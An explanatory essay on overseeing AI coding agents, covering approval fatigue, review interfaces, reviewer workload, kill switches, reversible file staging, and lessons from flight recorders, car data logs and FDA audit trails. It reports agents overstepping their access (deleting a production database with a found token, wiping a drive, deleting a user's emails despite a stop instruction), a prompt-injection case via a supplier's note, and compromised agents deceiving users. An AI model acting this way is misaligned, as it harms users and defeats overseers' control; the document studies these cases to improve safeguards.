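Many people who use coding agents stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

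Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The data fit this explanation, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect how long users took to change the setting.

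Interruption counts also reflect steering more than safety. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The figures can't show how many harmful actions nobody interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch closely for that long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one of 12 interviewees described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

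By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run almost any program on a computer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. A 97% approval rate is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to say no sometimes. But rejecting a plan often means wanting a different approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures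 of vigilance.

When a product uses past approvals to decide which actions no longer need approval, it matters why the approval rate is high. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a harness treated 50 approvals given out of fatigue as a preference, it would stop asking for approval just when the operator had stopped reading the requests.

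### Whether reviewers catch harmful actions

To measure how closely people read permission prompts, researchers need to know which requests are harmful. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

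The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it had missed, so adding this kind of human review as a final check would have raised the total to 943, an increase of less than one percentage point.

The study has important limits. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands each reviewer would have blocked, and a reviewer can score well on dangerous commands by refusing a lot. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent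 confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

Better information can improve human review, though the review may take longer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the violation. To catch it, the reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file.

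Hossain and colleagues tested four ways to present such requests. Eighty volunteers, 20 per interface, each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions. The plainest interface showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, had the same facts as the log but connected them in one statement, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

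| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Time for 100 requests at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 39 minutes |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 64 minutes |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 55 minutes |

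Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. After adjustment, the ledger did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but this advantage was uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either interface. One sentence may not be enough to explain a long chain of files.

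Even with the shortest description, these volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half the requests they saw were harmful and reviewing was their only task, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous prompt among many routine ones as they tried to get something else done. Real use is much closer to the testers' situation, so people at work would probably refuse a smaller share of harmful requests than the volunteers did.

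People do worse still when the agent gives them misleading information. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that had been compromised, for example by a note hidden in a résumé. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the deception, and in some scenarios experts were more susceptible than non-experts. An approval screen should therefore show facts from the harness's record of tool calls. The ledger does this with a monitor that never relies on the agent's description of its work.

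### How much one person can review

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each making 20 tool calls an hour, and sends 10% of the calls to a person:

`50 × 20 × 0.10 = 100 requests an hour`

One reviewer working without breaks would have 36 seconds for each request. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, a reviewer with short descriptions would need 27 minutes of every hour. With the ledger they would need 55 minutes, and with the log they would fall behind by about seven requests an hour. These estimates are probably low, because a few slow decisions raise the average above the median. Requests also arrive in bursts, and a reviewer who is busy 55 minutes of every hour will build up a queue during each burst.

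If 1% of requests were harmful, the reviewer would see about eight in an eight-hour day. At the study's rates, they would approve four or five with the short description and about two with the ledger. Fatigue would probably raise both numbers. The testers in Anthropic's study had become much less careful after 50 prompts, and this reviewer would see that many in half an hour.

Sending fewer requests reduces the load more than hiring a second reviewer, which would halve it. A hundred requests an hour is over eight times the manageable rate in ISA-18.2, which is two alarms per ten minutes, or 12 an hour. The comparison is rough, because someone reviewing an approval request usually doesn't have to diagnose a fault under time pressure. To stay within 12 requests an hour, the company could send only 1.2% of its 1,000 hourly calls for approval.

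That is enough to review irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible. At that rate, the company's agents would make about eight such calls an hour, few enough for one person to read properly. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls, and a company whose agents mostly send emails would have a much higher share. Reviewing only irreversible calls also relies on the harness correctly identifying them, and on some other protection for the remaining 99%.

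### Stopping an agent that is already working

In the OpenClaw case, Summer Yue noticed that the agent was deleting her emails, understood that it was breaking her instruction, and told it to stop, but her command did not take effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026).

An instruction to stop that is typed as a message is more text for the AI model to read. The harness has to deliver the message, which it may not do until the current command has finished. The model then has to read it, give it more weight than the original task, and stop requesting tool calls. Each of these steps can fail. Yue's earlier instruction to wait for approval had depended on the same model and had already been lost.

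The harness can stop an agent regardless of what the model outputs, by blocking further tool calls and terminating commands that are still running on the computer. Yue achieved much the same thing by killing the processes on the Mac mini, but she had to run to it first. Operators should therefore be able to stop an agent from anywhere they can give it instructions, such as a phone, and the harness should confirm that the agent has stopped.

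Accounts differ on how much Yue lost. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete them. Either way, the agent worked through the inbox with many separate commands, so an enforced stop could have saved the remaining emails.

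The Cursor agent that erased PocketOS's production database left no such opportunity. According to Jer Crane's account, summarised in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It used an access token it had found, and the company hadn't realised the token could authorise the deletion. The Verge advises some caution about the details because part of the account comes from the agent's own explanation.

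The deletion took nine seconds. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took 16 seconds to answer the simplest approval prompt, even with the request already in front of them. The agent also did all the damage with a single call. An operator who stopped it one second later would have prevented its next action, but Railway would already have received the request.

Effective protection had to come before or after the call. PocketOS could have kept such a powerful token out of the agent's reach. Railway could have required separate confirmation from a person, or kept deleted volumes for a few days before erasing them. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge, but the summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes a 30-hour outage to the deletion. PocketOS's customers needed that software to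 rent out cars.

### Making actions reversible

Undo is particularly valuable for agents because people may not recognise the damage in time to stop it. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, including security flaws that had not yet caused harm. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Users usually noticed the harm immediately, but 10% found out later.

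Among the reports that showed whether people could recover, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial), 29% involved recovery that took substantial effort, and 31% involved easy recovery. People are more likely to report serious losses than minor ones, so these percentages probably overstate how often ordinary mistakes are permanent. Still, they show that many people run agents on files they cannot restore.

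In a widely reported case from late 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, said he had asked its agent to clear a project's cache (a folder of temporary files) and it had deleted the entire contents of his D: drive. He was using Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. The delete command was set to run without confirmation, and it bypassed the Recycle Bin, the usual way to undo a deletion in Windows.

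An approval prompt might have helped, but only if he had noticed that the command pointed to the top of the drive rather than the cache folder. Limiting the agent to the project folder would have protected the rest of the drive even if he had approved the command without reading it. For files inside the project folder, he would still have needed a backup the agent couldn't delete.

Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS to make such mistakes reversible. It sits between the agent and the computer's real files, and works as follows:

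- When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area. The agent sees the new version, but the original stays where it was.
- After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command affected. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
- If the agent tries to read something sensitive, such as a private key, YoloFS blocks the attempt until the user decides.
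- At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't do either.

This lets users do most of their review when they can see a command's actual effects, instead of guessing them from the command. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code in the script. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its task, but they remained staged for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from users. The researchers were testing their own system. Users also lose much of the benefit if they commit everything without looking.

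Staging can't reverse everything. Restoring a file doesn't make a password secret again once an agent has sent it to an attacker, so YoloFS asks before an agent reads sensitive files. YoloFS also covers only files on the computer, so it could not have restored PocketOS's database at Railway. Other services can offer similar protection by saving emails as drafts, delaying payments or keeping deleted records for a fixed period.

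Developers often rely on Git to undo changes, but Git tracks only selected files and stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. The Claude Code agent that followed links out of a test folder deleted both the files and their history. A backup is useful only if the agent's account can't modify it and somebody has restored it at least once. Railway's backups failed the first condition because permission to delete the volume included permission to delete its backups.

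### Approving steps, plans or outcomes

An operator can approve each step, approve a plan before the agent starts, or review the outcome afterwards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that designers should explicitly choose a form of oversight for each of deletions, payments, permission changes and external messages, though it need not be the same for all of them. The best choice depends on when an important error would become visible and whether anyone could still reverse it then.

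| What the person reviews | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | A few irreversible actions whose effects are clear from the request | Attention falls as requests accumulate, and each step can look harmless |
| The plan | A long task where the main risk is a misunderstood goal | The agent may do something the plan didn't mention |
| The outcome | Reversible work that a person can check thoroughly | A plausible result can hide an error |

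Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the experiments on approval support it, though they don't justify removing step approval for the rare action that nobody can undo. For example, a request to pay a particular supplier £40,000 contains most of what the reviewer needs, and reading it takes only a minute.

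When the operator approves a plan, they answer fewer questions, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan approval mainly as a way to reduce fatigue. Approval also lets the operator correct a misunderstanding before the agent does any work. But the plan can't include instructions that the agent hasn't read yet, such as those hidden in the supplier's note, so the harness still has to block actions outside the approved plan or ask the operator about them.

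Outcome review suits software particularly well because developers can test code before they release it, but people still miss many errors. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect, an error that passed the checks provided. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

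Participants readily spotted defects when a check failed visibly, but this may have made them more vigilant only briefly. They caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the comparison is too small to be conclusive. Time spent was a clearer sign of careful review. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A company that wants outcome review to work has to allow time for it, which reduces the time saved by using an agent.

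A better display of the agent's work may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, using an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, people had to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers later designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their overall accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

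A reviewer can rely more on independent tests written before the agent starts than on a plausible explanation. A record of the agent's actions also helps, because some harm, such as copying a file elsewhere, leaves no trace in the finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) finds that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited agent actions, and recommends reviewing those actions separately from the code.

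An operator can combine the three forms in a single task. For the auditor's invoices, they could approve a plan for the agent to calculate totals and send only those. The agent could then work without interruption on copies of the invoices, with no ability to send anything. When the report is ready, the operator would open the attachment, check that it contains only totals, and approve one request to send it. If the agent changed the file after that, the approval would no longer apply.

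## What aircraft, cars and regulated computer systems record

If the auditor received raw invoice rows despite these precautions, someone would have to find out whether the operator had approved them or the agent had changed the file afterwards, and only a record made at the time could show which. Accident investigators have faced this kind of question for decades, and the recorders they asked for record a person's actions separately from the machine's.

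### Flight recorders

An airliner carries a cockpit voice recorder, which stores speech and other sounds, and a flight data recorder, which stores measurements from the instruments and controls. The US rule for airlines, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists 91 of these measurements, called parameters. The required number depends mainly on the aircraft's age. Some aircraft built before October 1991 need only 18, while those built after 19 August 2002 need 88. The last three apply only to newer Boeing 737s.

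The data recorder runs from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline has to keep the data from the last 25 hours of operation. After an accident that ends the flight, the airline must remove the recorder and keep the data for at least 60 days.

| What the recorder stores | Examples | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Autopilot and automatic throttle modes, and whether each system is engaged | What was flying the aircraft, and by which rule? |
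| Target | Selected altitude, vertical speed and flight path | What was the automation trying to achieve? |
| Pilot input | Position of the column, wheel and pedals, and the force on them | What was the pilot doing? |
| Command | Thrust command; on newer 737s, the command from the yaw damper, which makes small rudder corrections | What did the automation ask for? |
| Response | Position of the elevators, ailerons and rudder; pitch, roll and acceleration | What did the aircraft do? |

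An aircraft's brake pressure shows how hard the brakes were working, but not whether the pilots or the automatic brakes applied it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012) therefore requires a separate record of the brake pedals.

In a case like Nagoya, an investigator needs the positions of both the column and the tailplane to see that the co-pilot and autopilot were in conflict, and needs to know about the go-around mode to understand why. An investigator with only the column's position would expect the aircraft to descend, and one with only the tailplane's position might think a pilot had set it to climb.

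Some manufacturers thought this level of detail excessive. Embraer argued that if mechanical links connect the controls to the surfaces, a recorder needs only one of the two positions, because investigators can derive the other. The FAA rejected this argument in *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997), replying that past investigations had needed both and that derived values can involve too many variables to support a finding of probable cause.

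Two Boeing 737 accidents prompted the rule. United Airlines flight 585 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991 and USAir flight 427 near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing everyone on board both aircraft. Both had rolled out of control, but neither recorder stored the position of the rudder or its pedals, so investigators could not look up whether a pilot had pressed a pedal or the rudder had moved by itself. When the FAA published its rule in 1997, the NTSB had not been able to determine a probable cause for either crash.

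The NTSB relied on simulations and tests of the valve that controlled the rudder. In 1999 it concluded that the rudder on flight 427 had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command, and in 2001 it reached a similar conclusion about flight 585. Investigators took more than four years for one crash and ten for the other, though two more recorded parameters might have settled the question quickly. FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* reports that the NTSB also thought Boeing's changes to the rudder system left other failures possible. The parameters that now apply only to 737s cover the yaw damper and the standby rudder valve.

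Recording 91 parameters still leaves gaps. The Code of Federal Regulations calls for recording the autopilot's mode once a second, along with the modes that are controlling the flight path and speed. During the MD-88's climb past 5,000 feet, the autopilot was in altitude capture mode for only a tenth of a second, so a recorder sampling once a second could miss it. The appendix doesn't mention armed modes.

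A modern recorder could have shown the Air Inter investigators whether the autopilot was using "-33" as a vertical speed or a flight path angle, because selected vertical speed and selected flight path are separate parameters. It would not necessarily have shown whether the pilot had pressed the wrong button or the button had failed, because the list has no parameter for the button itself.

### Automated cars

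In cars, the data also has to show whether a person was supposed to be driving. Doherty (2021), who co-chaired a United Nations working group on the subject, writes in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that the group aimed to record enough to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the regulators later agreed that people could also use the data to settle liability, but that this was not its main purpose.

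The first detailed requirements came in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the regulation on automated lane keeping that also sets the rules for takeover requests. Each car needs a data storage system for automated driving, usually shortened to DSSAD, which makes an entry for each of these events:

- The driver activates the automated system.
- The system deactivates. The entry gives the reason: the driver used the off switch, or overrode the system by steering, braking or accelerating.
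- The system asks the driver to take over. Possible reasons include a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned event, a system failure, and a driver who is unresponsive, unbuckled or out of the seat.
- The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input.
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends.
- The system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre.
- The car detects a collision, or something triggers its separate crash recorder.
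- The automated system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

Each entry includes the date, the time to the second and, where relevant, the reason. The time must be accurate to within one second, and entries with the same timestamp must preserve the order of events. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use, which matters when an update can change what a mode does.

The regulation sets no fixed retention period, and national law determines how long data must remain available. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the regulation treats 2,500 timestamps as about six months of use. Later amendments that allowed automated lane changes added lane-change events to the list, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

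An event log like this takes up far less space than a flight recorder's continuous measurements and can't miss a brief mode change that falls between samples. But it contains only the kinds of events its designers thought to include. The DSSAD doesn't store the car's speed, steering angle or location, or what its sensors detected. It shows that the car issued a takeover request, but not whether the driver noticed.

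The crash recorder covers some of this by storing measurements such as speed for a few seconds around a crash. But the data specified in UN Regulation No. 160 doesn't include the vehicle's identity or location, information about the driver, or the date and time. Investigators therefore need the DSSAD entry that shows when the crash recorder was triggered to work out when its data was recorded. That entry's timestamp may be off by up to one second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels about 36 metres.

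Investigators can use a car's recorded mode to establish whether automation was on before a crash. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier in a fatal crash. The NTSB found from the car's data that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had been on continuously for nearly 19 minutes. The car's sensor had not detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel in the last six seconds, and nobody had braked or tried to steer away.

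The data showed that Autopilot was steering when the car left its lane, but not who was responsible, because the driver was required to supervise Autopilot. The sensor also measured turning force on the wheel, so it might not have detected a hand resting lightly. The car predated Regulation No. 157, and the investigators depended on Tesla to supply and help interpret much of the data. A standard format reduces that dependence, which is especially important when the manufacturer has an interest in the result.

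New global rules for fully autonomous vehicles go further. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel technical regulation for countries under a different treaty. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they had six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them object.

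GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* shows how the working group wanted to fill the gaps. Besides activation and deactivation, a car would log when it leaves the conditions its automation can handle and how it falls back to a safer state. It would also save a continuous record of its movement and sensor information if a collision or similar event triggered it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group agreed to make camera images mandatory for the seven seconds before and after the trigger.

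These additions could show whether a pedestrian was visible before the car braked, which the older log can't. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* says the guidance has moved into an annex to the new rules. Regulation No. 157 still has its own requirements, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that Sweden asked in January whether the regulators intended to align the two sets. Until they do, two automated cars in the same crash could record quite different evidence.

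### Electronic records in medicine making

A medicine factory must be able to show how it made and tested each batch. If a chemist could replace a failed test result with a passing one without leaving a trace, an inspector would have no reason to question the batch. Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 1997, sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will accept electronic records instead of paper ones.

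Its central requirement is an audit trail, which must:

- come from the computer itself, with secure, time-stamped entries made independently of the person using it
- give the date and time whenever that person creates, changes or deletes a record
- leave earlier information readable after a change
- last at least as long as the record it describes
- be available for the FDA to review and copy.

Suppose a batch needs at least 95% of the stated amount of a drug, and a chemist changes a result from 94.1% to 95.3%. The audit trail must preserve the original 94.1% and show when the change happened. The chemist might have corrected a typing error or hidden a failure. Part 11 does not explicitly require a reason for the change, although later FDA guidance describes an audit trail as covering who, what, when and why.

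Other parts of the rule help to establish who made the change. The company must limit access to authorised people, check their authority to perform each operation and, where appropriate, check that data comes from a valid source. An electronic signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may reuse it. A signed record must give the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. If the record omitted the meaning, a manager who had approved a result could later claim only to have seen it.

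The company must also validate the system by showing that it works reliably and can reveal invalid or altered records. But an audit trail protects only what enters the system. If a chemist tests a sample twice on an unconnected instrument and enters only the second, passing result, the trail will still be consistent. Investigators would need the instrument's own records to find the first test.

### Transparency standards and the ethical black box

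IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, applies to autonomous systems of any kind. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield et al., 2021), an account of the draft, describes the levels for users. Level 1 requires information about how the system behaves, such as a manual, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. A level 5 system explains its behavior continuously and adapts the explanations to what the user needs to know. A system that met these levels would answer several of the pilots' questions about their automation.

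Separate scales for each group can show that a robot explains itself well to its user but keeps no evidence for an investigator, which a single score would hide. The standard does not decide which level a particular product needs, so a hospital buying a robot or the regulator approving it has to specify one.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They called the recorder ethical because investigators would use it to find out how and why a robot had caused harm, and so who was accountable, though the device itself would not make ethical judgements.

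They also argued that people trust airlines partly because independent investigators examine accidents and publish what they find. A recorder would achieve little if only the manufacturer could read it, or if nobody had a duty to investigate. This part of their case is strong because aviation's safety record depends on independent investigation and published findings as well as on the recorder.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker for deciding what to record. Most airliners have similar controls, so one list of parameters suits nearly all of them. A care robot, a warehouse robot and a delivery drone have much less in common. A robot that follows written rules can store the rule behind each action, but one that relies on a learned model may have no equally clear explanation to store.

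### What useful records have in common

The established designs suit very different machines, but they meet most of the same needs.

| Requirement | Flight data recorder | Regulation No. 157 | Part 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common clock | All data aligned to within one second | Date and time accurate to within one second | Date and time from the computer |
| Mode in force | Sampled once a second | Logged when the system turns on or off | No specific field |
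| Source of each command | Separate data for pilots and automation | Reason for each deactivation or takeover request | Personal accounts and signatures |
| Result | Control surfaces and aircraft movement | Collisions and safety manoeuvres, but not the car's path | Changed value, with the earlier one preserved |
| Protection from change | Crash-protected unit with an underwater locator | Protection against tampering; data survives specified crash tests | Secure trail that users can't overwrite |
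| Retention | 25 hours of operation | Oldest entries overwritten when full, subject to national law | As long as the underlying record |
| Access | Airline keeps the documents needed to decode the data | Standard interface and manufacturer's instructions | FDA can review and copy |

Part 11 has no field for the mode because it concerns changes that people make to records, while the other two concern machines acting by themselves. A system that acts by itself and also lets people change records needs to record both the mode and the person's identity. A crash-proof case protects data from fire and impact but would not stop someone from altering it. Records of AI agents' actions need cryptographic protection against alteration far more than they need a strong case.

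Records need to be kept long enough for someone to realise that they matter. In July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada A320 lined up to land on a taxiway at San Francisco, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the ground before climbing away. By the time airline officials learned how serious the incident was, the two-hour voice recorder had overwritten the audio from the approach. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), this left the NTSB without direct evidence of the crew's decisions and coordination. The rule raises the minimum recording time to 25 hours for newly manufactured aircraft.

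### Privacy and cost

Many pilots opposed longer voice recordings. In comments to the FAA, pilots and their unions warned that employers or prosecutors could use the recordings, including conversations from earlier, unrelated flights, against them. Some also expected crews to speak less openly, which could make flying less safe.

The FAA replied that its rules prohibit it from using the recordings for civil penalties or action against a pilot's certificate. It also said it doesn't control what an airline does with a recorder after the airline gets it back, and told pilots to take that concern to the airlines. This leaves the fear of misuse by employers largely unresolved. Limits on who can use a record, and for what, have to cover its owner as well as the government.

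Regulators can also protect privacy by collecting less, but investigators then lose information. Leaving the date and location out of a car's crash recorder makes it harder to track a driver but also harder to match the data to a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* suggests restricting access instead. The car would record when its automation was turned on or off, but data-protection rules could limit who sees the timestamps. This seems better for data investigators are likely to need, since they can be given access later but can't recover what the car never stored.

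Companies mostly object to the cost. After Part 11 took effect, they complained that broad readings of it made compliance far more expensive than expected and discouraged new technology. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would interpret the rule narrowly and generally not enforce some requirements, including those specific to audit trails, while it reconsidered them. Companies still had to follow other record-keeping laws, and the FDA advised them to decide whether to use audit trails based on the risk to product quality and safety.

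Aircraft manufacturers made similar complaints about flight recorders. ATR estimated that recording the controls and warnings the FAA wanted would cost $100,000 per aircraft, plus the time out of service. The FAA accepted that the changes were expensive and might not improve safety immediately, but considered the data worth collecting to explain accidents and detect dangerous trends.

Adding a longer-running recorder costs less in a new aircraft than in an existing one. The FAA estimated in 2026 that a 25-hour voice recorder would add at most $5,209 to the cost of equipping a new aircraft, because the aircraft would need a two-hour recorder anyway. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft would cost about $25,000, or roughly $582 million across the 23,273 aircraft the agency counted, before any extra installation work.

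## What an AI agent's audit record must contain

A trace is the raw step-by-step record of an agent's run, and developers use it mainly to find bugs. An audit record has to satisfy someone who wasn't there and who may not trust the company that kept it. It therefore needs particular fields and protection against later changes, both of which even a long trace may lack.

### From the verdict to the evidence

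Nian and colleagues start from the finding an auditor wants to reach and work back to the evidence it requires. They write this finding, or verdict, as:

`V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)`

Here `s` is the action under audit and `c` is its context. `ν` (nu) is the answer under a stated policy, either "comply" or "violate". `r` is the component, or the chain of people and components, responsible for the action, and `σ` (sigma) is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part of the verdict depends on a different condition.

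| Part | Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s` | Recoverable actions | What happened? | Coverage: the share of relevant actions in the record. Fidelity: the average share of required fields that survive for each recorded action |
| `c` | Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | The share of the run's phases that the record shows, and the amount of activity in the missing ones |
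| `ν` | Decidable rules | Did the action comply? | The share of rules that the record can settle, and the delay before it reveals a violation |
| `r` | Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | The share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility, and the average length of chain recovered |
| `σ` | Trustworthy evidence | Can anyone rely on the record? | Four levels of protection (none, append-only, hash-chained, signed), and the time needed to verify it |

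An audit record can fail any one of the five requirements while meeting the other four. For example, a log might list every database query but omit what the agent asked for. Nian and colleagues therefore require all five, though they don't formally prove that five are enough.

This argument applies to verdicts that an auditor reaches from the record alone, but investigators also use other evidence. The NTSB eventually explained the two Boeing 737 crashes without any record of the rudder's position. The recipient of an email has a copy, whatever the sender's log contains. Investigators can sometimes reach a finding despite a poor record, but the finding takes longer and is easier to dispute.

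### The email example in numbers

Nian and colleagues give the example of an AI system that emails information it should not have disclosed. To illustrate the measures with invented numbers, suppose the system took ten relevant actions during its run.

| Phase | Relevant actions | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Two database queries, a call to an outside service, reading a template, saving a draft | All five |
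| First attempt | Trying to send the email, which a filter blocks | Yes |
| Revision | Editing the draft, looking up the recipient's address | Both |
| Approval | The employee approves the new draft | No |
| Sending | Sending the email | Yes |

The log contains nine of the ten actions, so its coverage is 0.9. Suppose an auditor needs five fields for each action: the tool, its arguments, the result, the time and the approval status. The log records only the first four, so its fidelity, which is measured only on logged actions, is 0.8. Altogether, the log holds 36 of the 50 fields the auditor needs, or 72%.

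Four of the five phases appear in the log, so phase coverage is also 0.8. The gap is one action long. Nian and colleagues measure gap size separately because a missing phase could contain one action or a thousand.

The company requires approval for every outgoing email. The log records that a filter blocked the first email and that a second one went out, but not whether anyone approved the second. The auditor therefore can't find either compliance or a violation, and Nian and colleagues call this third outcome "undecidable". More entries of the same kind would not help, because none would have an approval field. If the company has four rules and the auditor can settle the other three from the log, the share of decidable rules is 0.75.

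The auditor also can't tell whether the employee never approved the email or the log failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might resolve it. An entry showing that the harness requested approval and received none is much stronger evidence than a gap in the log.

The measures have practical weaknesses. Coverage in this example is 0.9, even though the missing action is the one that matters most. An agent that recorded 10,000 harmless file reads and left out one deletion would score 0.9999. Nian and colleagues let each company set its own minimum scores but give no guidance on what they should be. A sensible company would set a separate, stricter minimum for irreversible actions.

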